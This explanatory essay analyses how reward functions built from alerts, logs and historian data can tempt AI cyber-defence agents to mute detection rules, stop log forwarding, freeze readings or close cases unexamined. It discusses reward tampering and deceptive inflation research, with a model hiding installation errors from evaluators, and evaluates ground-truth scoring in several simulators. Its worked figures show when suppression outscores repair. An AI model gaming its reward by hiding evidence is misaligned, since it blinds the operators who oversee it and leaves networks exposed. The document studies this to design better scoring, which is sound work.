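Harm that the agent can't hide reduces the incentive to mute. Suppose an intruder left alone may halt production, which carries a 100-point penalty that muting can't remove, and re-imaging always prevents the halt. Muting then no longer earns more reward than re-imaging once the chance of a halt reaches about one episode in five.

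### Alerts

ATT&CK, a public knowledge base of attackers' methods run by the American non-profit MITRE, has several entries on suppressing records. They describe intruders rather than defence agents, but the operator misses a suppressed alarm in either case.

MITRE's *Alarm Suppression* (2020) describes attackers on industrial plants as trying to keep alarms from going out and to keep people from responding to the alarms that come in. A defence agent could do the first by muting a detection rule and the second by closing a case.

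After the agent mutes a rule, the operator sees a shorter alert queue. The muted host looks the same as one where nothing is happening, so the operator loses the prompt to investigate it. The log entries usually still reach the central server, and an analyst who becomes suspicious can run the rule over them later, but by then the attacker has had more time to act. An agent could also raise a rule's threshold or lower its severity instead of muting it. MITRE's *Modify Alarm Settings* warns that changed reporting settings can also stop devices from taking protective action, since some automatic responses depend on a report.

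Closing a case without investigating it leaves more of a record than suppressing the alert. The alert stays in the archive with a label such as "false positive", and the operator sees a case that somebody has apparently dealt with. Later alerts may also be hidden if the case system files repeats under the closed case. If the reward depends on the number of open cases, closing a case this way raises the reward as much as solving it. In the example, closing all 50 expected alerts would reduce the reward by 0.01 points each, or 0.5 points in total, compared with 20 points for re-imaging.

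MITRE points out that an attacker may have to silence several alarms to hide one event, and the same goes for an agent. This increases the total penalty for suppression, though perhaps not enough to discourage it. At 0.1 points per mute, the agent in the example could mute 199 rules and still lose fewer points than by re-imaging.

The entry cites one real case, the Maroochy water breach in Australia, in which the attacker suppressed alarm reports to the central computer. A missing alarm is hard to notice because a working alarm is silent most of the time. *Inhibit Response Function (TA0107)*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), similarly notes that protective functions are generally dormant, so reporting can appear fine after someone has altered it.

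### Logs

An agent can clear a log or stop forwarding it, and the two leave different gaps.

If the agent clears the log on a host after the forwarding program has copied the entries to the central server, the loss is small. Any entries not yet copied are gone, and the operator, who normally works from the central server, may not notice.

If the agent stops log forwarding, the host keeps writing its own log, but the central server receives nothing from it. Every detection rule that needs those entries immediately stops working, even though no one has muted it. The gap is easy to notice for a server that normally writes thousands of lines an hour, but for a rarely used workstation it may look like normal inactivity. The entries can be recovered only until the host overwrites them or someone re-images it.

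An ordinary repair can therefore destroy evidence. Re-imaging a host removes the local log along with the intruder, and if forwarding had already stopped, nobody can then establish what the intruder did. A restore can also break logging if the "known good" image predates the forwarding program. MITRE's *Loss of View* (2020) records that the attackers in the FrostyGoop incident caused the same effect by downgrading devices to firmware that had no monitoring. A defence agent could do much the same by accident with an old image, and if its reward were computed from logs, it would then be rewarded for a host that had only stopped sending them.

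MITRE uses "loss of view" for a sustained or permanent loss of reporting that someone must fix by hand at the equipment, for example by restarting it. The loss hides the current state of operations, though the physical process may continue unaffected. MITRE's examples include KillDisk, malware that erases system logs and the part of the disk a computer needs to start, and Fuxnet, which cut communication with sensors. MITRE uses *Denial of View* for a shorter interruption, in which the display recovers once the interference ends. Short interruptions can be hard to detect in an audit because an agent could stop a feed during an incident and restart it afterwards, so every logger would be working by the time anyone checks.

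### Historian data

With a historian, the agent doesn't have to remove anything. It can stop the collection, freeze a value or record less often.

When collection stops, the operator sees a gap or a display that keeps showing the last value received. The measurements for that period are lost unless the controllers keep their own. An agent can stop collection without touching the historian. According to MITRE, attackers changed the passwords on controllers at US water utilities in 2026, and the utilities lost monitoring of their equipment. Resetting passwords is also a standard defensive action, and an agent that reset the password the historian uses to collect data would stop collection too.

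A frozen value is worse for the operator than a missing one, because it looks like a real reading. The trend stays flat and within limits whatever the real temperature or pressure is. MITRE's *Manipulation of View* (2020) covers this kind of falsehood and warns that operators who trust it may issue commands that cause serious failures. Stuxnet, the malicious software that sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, replayed earlier process readings to the operators. Anyone who analyses the archive later also gets the false values, whereas a gap would at least show that data is missing.

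Coarser sampling is the subtlest of the three because every stored value is true. Suppose a pressure exceeds its limit for four minutes. A historian that samples once a minute stores four readings above the limit, while one that samples every half hour has about a 13% chance of storing any. If the reward deducts a point for each excursion in the archive, the change removes 87% of the expected penalty without improving the plant's operation. Widening the margin works in the same way when the historian stores a value only after it has moved by a set margin. The operator sees a smoother trend and may well mistake it for better control.

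### Reward tampering

In AI safety research, the more general term for this is reward tampering, which *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) defines as an agent's inappropriate influence on the process that produces its reward. The paper divides it into two kinds. An agent tampers with the reward function when it changes the program that computes the reward, or the feedback that trains that program. A defence agent that edited the scoring script would be doing this. The other kind is tampering with the function's input, which means changing the information the program receives. Muting alerts, stopping log feeds and freezing historian values are all input tampering.

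A defender can exploit the shortcuts in Yawning Titan's reward without suppressing any data. If it tolerates three intruders because the penalty starts at a fourth, it has found a state that the reward function scores too highly, and every record of that state may be accurate. Everitt and colleagues call this gaming, and they treat input tampering as a special case in which the agent first changes how the records relate to the state.

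In their example, an agent on a grid should push diamonds, not rocks, into a goal area. The reward counts the diamonds visible in the goal area, and the agent can see only four tiles. Some tiles add a fake diamond to the agent's view, like a picture taped to a camera lens. The agent collects the most reward by covering its whole view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area.

Everitt and colleagues analyse such cases with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from each variable to whatever it directly affects. In network defence, the relevant path runs from the agent's action to the logger's settings, then to the records, and then to the reward. The agent can gain reward this way only if the path exists, but the path doesn't guarantee that it can or will. The arrows on this path represent the first two conditions for suppression. The third condition, the relative penalty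 for suppression, has to be calculated separately.

The incentive to tamper with records also depends on whether the agent needs them itself. If the agent and the reward function share the same observations, an agent that corrupts them damages its own information and may do worse later. This deterrent disappears when they use separate observations. Designers of defence systems could easily create this problem, because it is natural to let the agent read raw sensor data and to compute its reward from the alert queue the analysts use. Such an agent could empty the queue without losing any of its own information.

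One remedy that Everitt and colleagues discuss, which they credit to Hibbard, is to compute the reward from the agent's belief about the state instead of from the raw observations. The muting example shows how it could help. Suppose the agent starts with a 50% belief that the host is compromised, and that a compromised host has a 50% chance of raising an alert in any step. After $n$ silent steps, Bayes' rule gives

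$$P(\text{compromised})=\frac{1}{1+2^{n}},$$

which is about 3% after five steps. If the agent's model includes the fact that the rule is muted, however, silence carries no information and the belief stays at 50%. The agent gains nothing by muting. The remedy has limits, which the paper acknowledges. The reward function has to interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, and some observations have to reveal the truth sooner or later.

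### Alert tuning and isolated hosts

Security teams often mute alerts for good reason, such as when a rule fires every night on the backup program and wastes their attention. Everitt and colleagues allow for this by calling a change tampering only if it takes the relation between state and records beyond its intended range of variation, which the owner has to define.

It helps to separate what an action does to the network from what it does to the records. Write $x$ for the condition of the hosts and services and $\ell$ for the condition of the loggers and rules, so that the true state is the pair $(x,\ell)$. Leave aside the direct cost of acting, and let $R(x,\ell)$ be the part of the reward that the program computes from the records. If an action changes the state to $(x',\ell')$, the change in reward is

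$$\underbrace{R(x',\ell)-R(x,\ell)}_{\text{from the network}}+\underbrace{R(x',\ell')-R(x',\ell)}_{\text{from the records}}.$$

In the example, re-imaging the host and muting each bring 0.5 points per step. The gain from re-imaging comes entirely from a change in the network (provided the new image still logs), whereas muting changes only the records.

Isolating the host can stop some malicious activity and hide the rest. Suppose 0.3 of the host's 0.5 alerts per step come from the intruder's attempts to reach other machines, and 0.2 from activity on the host itself. Isolation stops the attempts, a real gain of 0.3. If it also cuts the host off from the log server, the other 0.2 alerts disappear although the activity behind them continues, and the agent is credited with a gain of 0.5 instead of 0.3.

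A silent host after isolation isn't by itself evidence of suppression. The silence is acceptable if the isolation really contains the intruder, the operator's display marks the host as unobserved rather than clean, and the reward function still treats it as compromised until someone has examined it. Better still, the owner can leave one connection to the log server open so that no evidence is lost.

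For a muted rule, the criteria are a little different:

- The alerts it removes are nearly all false, judged by the state of the hosts and not by the label on the closed case.
- It covers a specific harmless pattern, such as one program on one server, and it expires.
- The raw log entries remain in storage, so that an analyst can run the rule on them again.
- Someone other than the agent approved it, for that rule and that host.
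- The agent's reward doesn't improve because of it.

Whether muting an alert rule is justified depends partly on how often the host is compromised. Take a rule that fires in 50% of steps on a compromised host and in 5% on a clean one. If the host is compromised in one step out of ten, about 53% of the alerts are true, and muting the rule is indefensible. If it is compromised in one step out of a thousand, only about 1% are true, and most teams would want to reduce the false alerts. Even then, narrowing the rule is better than muting it, because that 1% includes every intrusion the rule would have detected.

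MITRE's *Detection of Alarm Suppression* (2025) treats a change in a plant alarm's status as suspicious if no operator action accompanies it within a short period, typically 10 to 30 seconds, and related commands came from a source outside the approved list. It advises defenders to disregard activity that fully matches approved maintenance. These criteria are suited to detecting intruders, but a defence agent has valid credentials and would probably be on the approved list, so a check on who made the change could miss every alarm the agent suppresses. MITRE also lists a process value that crosses its alarm threshold with no alarm on record. This sign is more reliable for auditing an agent because it compares the alarm record with the state of the plant.

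### Deceptive inflation

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, evaluators compare pairs of an agent's attempts at a task and a program infers a reward from their choices, so the reward depends on what the agent appears to have done. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when the evaluators see only part of each attempt.

Let $G$ be the true return of an episode and $G_{\text{obs}}$ the return that an evaluator would expect from what is visible. The overestimation and underestimation errors are

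$$E^{+}=\max(0,\ G_{\text{obs}}-G),\qquad E^{-}=\max(0,\ G-G_{\text{obs}}).$$

A policy shows deceptive inflation relative to a reference policy if observers overrate it by more on average (higher average $E^{+}$) and it also looks better to them on average (higher average $G_{\text{obs}}$). The definition does not require an intention to deceive.

In the muting example, the state-based return is the truth and the alert-based return is the observer's estimate. The muting policy appears to score −0.1 but really scores −100.1, so observers overestimate it by 100 points. The re-imaging policy scores −20 either way. Muting is therefore deceptive inflation relative to re-imaging. Observers also overestimate the policy of ignoring the host, by 50 points, but it still looks worse than re-imaging, so it isn't deceptive inflation.

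Lang and colleagues call the opposite fault overjustification, in which the agent reduces underestimation by doing something that lowers its true return. For instance, a defence agent might run disruptive scans on hosts it already knows to be clean, to fill the log with good results. Rewarding an agent for visible evidence is likely to cause some overjustification.

The paper's main theorem assumes that each state always produces the same observation. Under that assumption, a policy that appears best but isn't must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both when compared with a policy that is best but doesn't appear so. Real detectors miss attacks at random, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to an alert feed. It also covers only optimal policies, which training may not reach.

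Lang and colleagues' example of deceptive inflation closely resembles log suppression. After installing graphics drivers, an agent can skip installing CUDA, a package for computing on graphics cards, attempt the installation normally, or attempt it with the error messages discarded. The evaluator sees only a log of the commands' output. If the log contains nothing about CUDA, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent skipped the step or hid a failure. When the evaluator gives too little weight to a hidden failure, training favours hiding the errors.

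They tested this with a simulated evaluator, and the level of suspicion at which the agent stopped hiding errors matched their calculation. They then corrected the training method for what the evaluator could and couldn't see. Across two examples with two settings each, the correction produced the best policy in three of the four cases. In the fourth, the agent kept hiding errors. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent has suppressed errors, so a program can't learn from the evaluator's choices that suppression is bad. This is discouraging for a network's owner, because knowing exactly what the records leave out didn't always make up for the missing information.

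### INASIM and rewards from plant state

In the industrial simulator INASIM, by contrast, alerts inform the agent but don't determine its reward. Mern, Silva and colleagues describe the simulator in *Reinforcement Learning for Industrial Control Network Cyber Security Orchestration* (2021). They built it to train a defender for a plant with 30 workstations, three servers (one of them a historian) and 50 programmable logic controllers, the small computers that run machinery. The defender knows the condition of the controllers but learns about compromised workstations and servers only through alerts, many of them false.

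Mern, Hatch and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Attack Mitigation for Industrial Control Systems*, used this reward for each simulated hour:

$$r=\big(1-0.05\,n_{\text{disrupted}}-0.1\,n_{\text{destroyed}}\big)+0.1\Big(1-\sum \text{cost}\Big)+r_{\text{end}}.$$

The counts are of controllers, the costs are for the defender's actions, and $r_{\text{end}}$ is a bonus for reaching the time limit of 5,000 hours. No term depends on alerts, so silencing a detector would earn the agent no reward and would deprive it of information it needs. If the attacker then disrupts 25 controllers, the defender loses 1.25 points an hour, the same as the penalty for re-imaging 250 workstations.

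The simulator's attacker suppresses evidence by removing its files from a host it controls, which cuts the chance that a human analyst finds the attacker from 50% to 25%. Mern and colleagues varied how effective this clean-up was and measured the effect on a defender they had trained at one fixed level of effectiveness. As the clean-up became more effective, the trained defender eventually began to fail, though a scripted playbook failed sooner and more sharply. The trained defender depended on its alerts regardless of who removed them, although the experiment tested only suppression by an attacker.

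INASIM avoids the incentive partly because it is a simulator. Mern and colleagues assume that the defender can directly observe whether an attack has disrupted a controller. In a real plant, the defender would rely on reports from the controllers, which Stuxnet showed can be false. Mern and colleagues also found that the agent couldn't learn a meaningful policy without an extra training reward based on changes in the number of compromised workstations and servers. The simulator can count those machines, but the owner of a live plant would have to estimate the number from alerts, so the first condition for suppression would hold again.

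In *Learning automated defense strategies using graph-based cyber attack simulations*, Nyberg and Johnson also separate the defender's observations from its reward. The defender receives alerts with adjustable rates of false and missed reports, while its reward depends on the targets the attacker has actually captured and on the running cost of the defences.

### Documented cases

None of the cyber-defence studies described so far reports a trained network defender that suppressed records, and few of them could have produced one. The actions in CAGE 2 and INASIM do not include muting a rule, clearing a log or reconfiguring a historian, and their rewards come from the simulated state. The lack of cases is therefore weak evidence about what an agent would do if it had such actions and a reward based on records.

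In other work, false observations came from an attacker rather than from the defender itself. Han, Hubczenko and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability in Autonomous Computer Network Defence*, let an attacker alter some of the compromise readings during training, and the defender learnt worse actions as a result.

The closest cases come from language models. Lang and colleagues cite two 2024 studies, by Denison and colleagues and by Wen and colleagues, as detailed evidence that deceptive behaviour of the kind they define can emerge when evaluators see only part of the work or have little time. They also cite OpenAI's published assessment of its o1 model, which found that the model sometimes knowingly gave incorrect information or omitted important information. These cases support the general mechanism, but none involves a network's alerts or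 logs, and they don't show how often a defence agent would do the same.

They do bear on the second condition, though. A designer can check every action on a CAGE 2 agent's menu for its effect on the records, but a language-model agent with a command line has no such menu. It can redirect error messages, stop a service or edit a detection rule with the same tool it uses for legitimate work, so its designer can't rule out suppression by leaving those actions off the menu.

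## Scoring policies by the true state of the network

Agents that lose points only when the attacker holds every node can earn a perfect return while the attacker holds more than half of the network. Bates and colleagues trained such agents in Yawning Titan on networks of 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 nodes. In the setting where the attacker moved first and the agents could place decoys as well as restore nodes, their average return was 0.0, the highest this reward allows. The attacker held an average of 9.3 nodes per step, on networks that averaged 17.4 nodes.

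An earlier, shorter paper, *Less is more?* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025), breaks down the number of compromised nodes by network size: 1.3 out of 2, 3.9 out of 5, 7.4 out of 10, 11.1 out of 20 and 22.8 out of 50. The agents had learnt to have at least one clean node at the end of each step, which was what they were rewarded for.

In the same setting, other agents that were rewarded for a completely clean network had one at the end of every step. They would therefore also have scored 0 under the total-loss reward, and the attacker held only 0.9 nodes in an average step. Relative to these agents, the total-loss agents are degenerate, because they get the same return (to one decimal place) with a defence that is about ten times worse.

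The pattern holds in more than one setting. This table compares the two kinds of agent, with results averaged over all five network sizes. "Basic" agents can scan the network or restore a node, and "extended" agents can also place a decoy. "Mixed" means the order of play changes from step to step.

| Actions and order of play | Total-loss reward: return | Nodes compromised | Clean-network reward: return | Nodes compromised |
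|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Basic, attacker first | −10.8 | 8.0 | 100.0 | 0.9 |
| Extended, attacker first | 0.0 | 9.3 | 100.0 | 0.9 |
| Basic, defender first | −3.0 | 9.6 | 5.6 | 5.1 |
| Extended, defender first | −2.6 | 9.0 | 93.5 | 0.3 |
| Basic, mixed | −0.1 | 12.2 | 8.4 | 7.7 |
| Extended, mixed | −0.5 | 12.5 | 25.1 | 6.9 |

When the attacker went first, adding decoys improved the total-loss agents' return from −10.8 to 0.0, but the number of compromised nodes rose from 8.0 to 9.3. The return alone would suggest that decoys had solved the problem. The clean-network return is a much better guide because it is higher when fewer nodes are compromised. How misleading a return is depends on the reward used, so Bates and colleagues generalise a bit too much when they report a "poor correlation" across all their rewards.

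The published returns and node counts are also inconsistent in places. With extended actions and the attacker first, agents that lost 1 point per compromised node had an average return of −492.9, or 4.9 compromised nodes at the end of each step. Their reported count is 4.1, but by definition it can't be lower than the number at the end of the step. The two columns probably come from different episodes, or one contains an error. A discrepancy of a node or two can't account for 9.3 compromised nodes, but small differences in the table deserve little weight.

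### Compromises within a step

The node counts come from what Bates and colleagues call the ground-truth score. A simulator usually computes the reward and the agent's next observation after both sides have moved. If the attacker takes a node and the defender restores it in the same step, neither the reward nor the observation shows the attack.

To catch such cases, the score also counts nodes in the middle of the step. For step $t$ it is

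$$\mathrm{Score}_{GT}(t)=\max\big(m_t^{\text{intra}},\,m_t^{\text{end}}\big),$$

where $m_t^{\text{intra}}$ is the number of compromised nodes during the step and $m_t^{\text{end}}$ the number at its end. Suppose the attacker holds two nodes and takes a third, and the defender then restores one. A reward based on the end of the step counts two compromised nodes and the score counts three. The published figures are averages per step, so lower is better.

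In these experiments the attacker attacks in 90% of steps, always successfully, and does nothing in the other 10%. When it moves first, the defender can't stop it from taking one node in each attack. The best possible score is therefore 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. An agent that reaches this score under the clean-network reward has a perfect return of 100, although the attacker was on the network at some point in about 90 of the 100 steps.

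How much those brief compromises matter depends on how long a step lasts in real time. An attacker may get nothing from a machine in ten seconds but steal every password on it in an hour. The score counts either case as one compromised node, which is cautious for a defender and reasonable when the simulator gives no durations within a step.

In the 2025 paper, Bates and colleagues described an earlier form of the score as a penalty of 1 for any step in which a node was compromised. By that definition the average could never fall below −1 per step, but the paper reports values as low as −26.48, so the calculation must already have counted compromised nodes. The 2025 figures match the later paper's wherever the settings overlap. The earlier score already checked the network after each move instead of after each step.

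### Comparing five rewards

Because the score ignores the training reward, it can compare agents whose returns are on different scales. Bates and colleagues used it on five rewards:

- The sparse positive reward gives 1 point when no node is compromised. In MiniCAGE, the attacker must also be in the user subnet for the agent to earn the point.
- The sparse negative reward deducts 1 point when every node is compromised or, in MiniCAGE, when the attacker disrupts the operational server.
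- The sparse positive-negative reward combines the two.
- The dense negative reward deducts 1 point per compromised node. Only the Yawning Titan experiments include it.
- The complex dense reward adds penalties for the agent's own actions. In MiniCAGE this is the default CAGE 2 reward.

They trained 25 PPO agents from different random starting points for each combination of reward, network size, order of play and action set in Yawning Titan, giving 3,750 policies. They ran each finished policy for 1,000 episodes of 100 steps. They then repeated the extended-action experiments with a deep Q-network (DQN), which learns to estimate the long-run value of each action. The scores below are for extended actions, averaged over every network size and order of play.

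| Reward | PPO score (95% interval) | Worst 5% with PPO | DQN score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sparse positive-negative | 2.00 (1.38–2.63) | 2.16 | 1.12 |
| Sparse positive | 2.69 (2.02–3.36) | 2.87 | 1.48 |
| Complex dense | 6.21 (5.10–7.32) | 6.52 | 5.44 |
| Dense negative | 6.29 (5.14–7.44) | 6.60 | 3.80 |
| Sparse negative | 10.29 (9.10–11.47) | 10.90 | 5.98 |

The gap widens as the network grows. On two nodes, the sparse positive reward led to a score of 0.60 and the dense negative reward to 0.98. On 20 nodes, the scores were 1.87 and 8.19.

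Only the better rewards contain positive numbers, but the sign of the reward doesn't explain why they do better. Bates and colleagues tested this on ten nodes by subtracting 1 from the sparse positive reward, so that a clean network earned 0 and anything else earned −1. With the attacker first, all 25 agents still reached the best possible score of 0.90. They also turned the dense negative reward into a positive one, with a point for each clean node, and it did about as well as the original (1.64 against 1.82 with extended actions). The first test also shows why a common score is useful, since two equally good policies can have returns of 100 and 0.

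A few of the printed numbers can't be right. The complex dense reward scores 8.73 on the five-node network, which would mean more compromised nodes than the network has. If the overall average of 6.21 is right, the score should be about 1.65. The paper's averages by order of play for this reward seem to include the faulty value, and the paper gives both 13.24 and 17.6 for the mixed order. The results for the 50-node network don't have this problem, so they are safer for comparing orders of play.

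### The order of play

Real attackers don't take turns with defenders. Hicks and colleagues recommend avoiding turn-based simulation where possible, and otherwise testing how sensitive a policy is to the order of moves. Bates and colleagues tried three orders. The attacker moves first in the standard order, and the defender moves first in the second. The third, which they call random, starts with either side and then reverses the order at every step, so the attacker sometimes gets two moves in a row.

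On the 50-node network with extended actions, the PPO agents scored as follows:

| Reward | Attacker first | Defender first | Mixed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sparse positive | 0.90 | 1.36 | 26.98 |
| Sparse positive-negative | 0.90 | 0.81 | 18.04 |
| Dense negative | 12.53 | 8.42 | 32.39 |
| Complex dense | 10.05 | 6.71 | 31.44 |
| Sparse negative | 22.84 | 24.33 | 33.10 |

When the defender moves first, it can place a decoy before the attack arrives, and the best possible score falls to 0. Of the 25 agents trained on the sparse positive reward, 23 scored 0, but none of the agents trained on the dense rewards did.

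The mixed order is harder but manageable. Consider a defender with basic actions that always restores a compromised node. When it moves first, it cleans up whatever is left, and the attacker then takes one node with 90% probability, leaving an average of 0.9 compromised nodes. In the next step the attacker moves first and usually takes a second node before the defender can respond, which raises the average to 1.8. The mean over the two steps is 1.35, exactly the score of agents trained on the sparse positive reward on ten nodes.

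On 50 nodes, the best agent trained on that reward, with decoys available, scored 0.94, while the average over all 25 agents was 26.98. A good policy exists, but training usually fails to find it. An owner who trained one agent and looked only at the published average for the standard order would probably get a worse policy than they expected.

The sparse positive reward also fails in one simpler setting. When the defender moves first and has no decoys, the network is clean at the end of a step only if the attacker does nothing, so the agent rarely earns a point. On 50 nodes, agents trained on this reward scored 12.68, compared with 8.30 for the dense negative reward. Bates and colleagues state that sparse positive rewards did best whatever the timing and the available actions, which is true of the overall averages but not of this case.

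Each agent faced the same order in training and evaluation. The experiments therefore show how well an agent can learn under each order, but not how a policy trained for one order performs under another, which is the test Hicks and colleagues ask for.

### MiniCAGE: which policy defends better?

Fewer compromised nodes is nearly always better in Yawning Titan, because all its nodes are alike. In MiniCAGE some hosts are worth far more than others, so the policy with the better score isn't necessarily the better policy. The table gives Bates and colleagues' results for PPO agents against the B-line attacker. The first five rows are averages per 100-step episode.

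| Measure | Default reward | Sparse positive | Sparse positive-negative | Sparse negative |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Disruptions of the operational server | 0.03 | 0.28 | 2.56 | 4.93 |
| Privileged access, operational server | 8.12 | 0.33 | 3.94 | 11.55 |
| Privileged access, enterprise hosts | 21.80 | 1.31 | 2.72 | 2.25 |
| Privileged access, user hosts | 4.20 | 20.64 | 22.16 | 1.07 |
| Restores by the defender | 85.58 | 66.33 | 75.18 | 28.60 |
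| Ground-truth score | 1.41 | 1.29 | 1.35 | 2.77 |
| Ground-truth score, worst 5% | 2.02 | 3.11 | 2.93 | 3.64 |
| Default reward per step, mean | −0.99 | −1.37 | −1.01 | −2.25 |
| Default reward per step, median | −1.09 | −0.97 | −0.96 | −2.04 |

The attacker disrupted the operational server about once in 33 episodes under the default reward and about once in four under the sparse positive reward. But it gained privileged access to the operational server about 25 times as often under the default reward as under the sparse positive reward, and to enterprise hosts about 17 times as often.

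The average scores, 1.29 and 1.41, hardly distinguish the two policies, and the 95% intervals overlap (1.24–1.34 and 1.31–1.51). The score counts a receptionist's workstation and the operational server as one host each, so it misses the main difference between the policies, which is where the attacker spends its time.

The access figures also have a weakness. Bates and colleagues describe them as successful privilege escalations, so they appear to count how often the attacker gained access, not how long it stayed. Agents trained on the sparse negative reward had the fewest escalations, about 15 per episode over all the hosts in the table, but by far the worst score. These agents probably left the attacker in place, so it didn't need to break in again.

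Bates and colleagues prefer the sparse policies. Under the sparse positive reward, 93% of the escalations were on user hosts, which have the fewest privileges on the network and matter least to production. Bates and colleagues argue that the default reward biases agents against restoring user hosts, because the penalty for one restore equals the penalty for ten steps of compromise there. Consistent with this, agents trained on the default reward restored user hosts 16 times per episode and enterprise hosts 57 times, while those trained on the sparse positive reward restored user hosts 63 times and enterprise hosts 3 times. The default-reward agents let the attacker through the outer subnet and fought it in the middle of the network.

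The order reverses in the worst 5% of results, with 2.02 compromised hosts under the default reward and 3.11 under the sparse positive one. The DQN agents show the same pattern, with 2.32 against 2.97. Bates and colleagues attribute the reversal to a higher chance that the attacker reaches and disrupts the operational server, and suggest that more tuning of the training might fix it. They also consider the possibility that the best way to protect the operational server at all costs is to sacrifice the enterprise hosts and keep the attacker stuck there, a strategy they call untenable for a real network.

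The source of those bad results determines whether an owner can avoid them by testing. Bates and colleagues define the measure over evaluation episodes, but they explain the MiniCAGE figures in terms of the worst 5% of policies. If the bad results come from one or two failed training runs, an owner can test all 25 agents and discard the failures. Testing won't remove the risk if good policies occasionally have terrible episodes.

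On these figures, an owner who cares only about attackers halting production should choose the default policy. One whose enterprise servers hold customer records should probably choose the sparse positive policy. The choice is less obvious for an owner who wants to avoid any halt in production, because the defender can cause one too. Agents trained on the default reward restored the operational server 11.9 times per episode, compared with 0.4 times for those trained on the sparse positive reward. If a restore takes the server out of service, the default policy causes 11.5 more interruptions per episode to prevent, on average, a quarter of an attack. That is worthwhile only if one disruption by the attacker does at least as much harm as about 46 restores. If each restore takes ten minutes, 46 take less than eight hours, and a serious attack on a plant could easily stop production for longer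 than that.

The default reward doesn't resolve this either. Under it, the agents trained on it have a slightly better mean score, but those trained on the two sparse rewards with a positive term have a better median. At 1 point per restore, restores account for about 86 of the 99 points the default agents lose in an average episode, so their return depends more on how often they restore machines than on the attacker.

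### Downtime the score doesn't count

The ground-truth score has no term for downtime, which leads to an odd winner in Yawning Titan, as the action counts show. Each cell gives restores, then decoys, per 100 steps with extended actions, averaged over network sizes.

| Reward | Attacker first | Defender first | Mixed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sparse positive | 100 / 0 | 0.6 / 99.4 | 59.1 / 40.9 |
| Sparse positive-negative | 100 / 0 | 32.7 / 67.3 | 73.5 / 26.5 |
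| Dense negative | 88.4 / 11.6 | 59.8 / 40.0 | 89.4 / 10.6 |
| Complex dense | 81.3 / 18.7 | 41.1 / 58.0 | 80.7 / 17.9 |
| Sparse negative | 67.6 / 32.0 | 43.0 / 38.1 | 82.4 / 16.9 |

When the attacker moves first, the policies with the best possible score restore a node in every step without having detected anything. The attack and the restore both happen before the next observation, so the agent always sees a clean network. About ten of the hundred restores follow no attack. If restoring a node took it out of service, one machine would always be down, and the policies would still get the best possible score of 0.90.

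Adding a penalty for restores wouldn't change the ranking in this column by much. The dense negative agents restored 88 nodes per episode and scored 4.13, so they would overtake the sparse positive agents only if one restore counted as much as having 28 nodes compromised for one step.

Under the sparse positive reward, swapping the order of play changes the policy from constantly restoring to constantly placing decoys. The policy the owner gets therefore depends on a convention of the simulator. One of the two may be far more disruptive for the owner than the other, but the score would not show this.

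### Benchmarks that count service

CAGE 4, a later challenge in the CAGE series, does count service in its scoring. A team of blue agents defends an enterprise network and loses points when simulated users can't complete their work or reach services, and when attacks succeed. Restoring a host takes five steps and loses the team 1 point, which a comment in the code describes as a penalty for the host's downtime.

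The return can change even when the network doesn't. In *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) found that the simulator ignores any order sent to an agent that is still busy with its previous action, but still deducts a point if the ignored order was a restore. The two publicly released defenders check whether an agent is busy before they send an order. When Rice and colleagues switched off that check in one of them, H-MARL Expert, its return fell by 146 points per episode, more than the roughly 131 it normally loses in total. The simulator carried out the same actions at every step, so the defence was as good as before.

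The challenge's evaluation script wouldn't have revealed this. Rice and colleagues report that it saves the observations, the executed actions and a total for each episode, but not the reward at each step or the true state. They had to write their own recorder to log which hosts the attacker held. Recording the true state as well as the observations mattered because the share of restores that hit a compromised host depended on which of the two they checked it against.

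*NetForge RL* (Jankowski, 2026), a newer simulator, reports several measures of the network's state alongside the return, including service uptime, the numbers of compromised and isolated hosts, the average time taken to contain an intrusion, the detection rate and the amount of stolen data. Jankowski says they are meant to distinguish careful defence from a degenerate policy that reduces compromises by making the network useless. Jankowski hasn't yet trained reference policies to convergence in all the scenarios, so it is not yet clear how well the measures expose such a policy.

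Jankowski also reports that state measures can mislead when the attacker is weak. A simple scripted attacker that skips reconnaissance never compromises a host in this simulator, so any defender looks excellent against it. A low count of compromised hosts is evidence of good defence only if the same attacker does real damage to an undefended network.

### State variables for a fuller score

Hicks and colleagues, who include two of the three authors of the ground-truth study, advise evaluators to record how often attackers hit hosts, which hosts and by what kind of attack. The blind spots above suggest a longer list. A simulator could log the following after every move:

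- Which hosts the attacker holds, with what level of access and for how long. Listing them by role would have separated the two MiniCAGE policies at once.
- Which services users can reach, and how much of their work succeeds. Outages caused by the attacker should be listed separately from those caused by the defender's restores and isolations.
- The damage already done, such as stolen data or halted production, since evicting the attacker doesn't undo it.
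- Which sensors, detection rules and log forwarders are working, as a share of those that should be.
- How complete the central log is. If $E$ is the set of events that the hosts should have logged and $A$ the set of entries in the archive, this is $|E\cap A|/|E|$, where an altered entry doesn't count as a match.
- How closely the historian's stored values follow the simulated plant, including any minutes for which it stored nothing.

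The last three variables matter even in a simulator that tracks every compromised host whether or not an alert arrives. An agent can mute a rule on a host that happens to be clean. No node is lost in that episode and the ground-truth score stays the same, but the muted rule won't raise an alert for the next intruder on that host. Recording these variables at every step also catches an agent that stops a log feed during an incident and restarts it before the episode ends.

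Reporting the variables separately is better than adding them up, because a single total needs weights, and two sensible owners can weigh a disruption and a restore very differently, as the MiniCAGE case shows. An owner who wants a pass mark can set a minimum for each variable, such as requiring that users can reach every critical service in 99% of steps.

Scoring the records also requires some additions to the environments, because the agents in these experiments could not mute rules or stop loggers. NetForge RL comes closer to supporting this score because its defenders read simulated Windows logs that include harmless background events, but Jankowski does not list log completeness among the measures.

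In the summary with the conference listing, Bates and colleagues conclude that a substantial fraction of current evaluation practice overstates what agents can do. Their experiments establish this for some rewards in two simulators, and the CAGE 4 results show that a return can also understate how well a defender performs.

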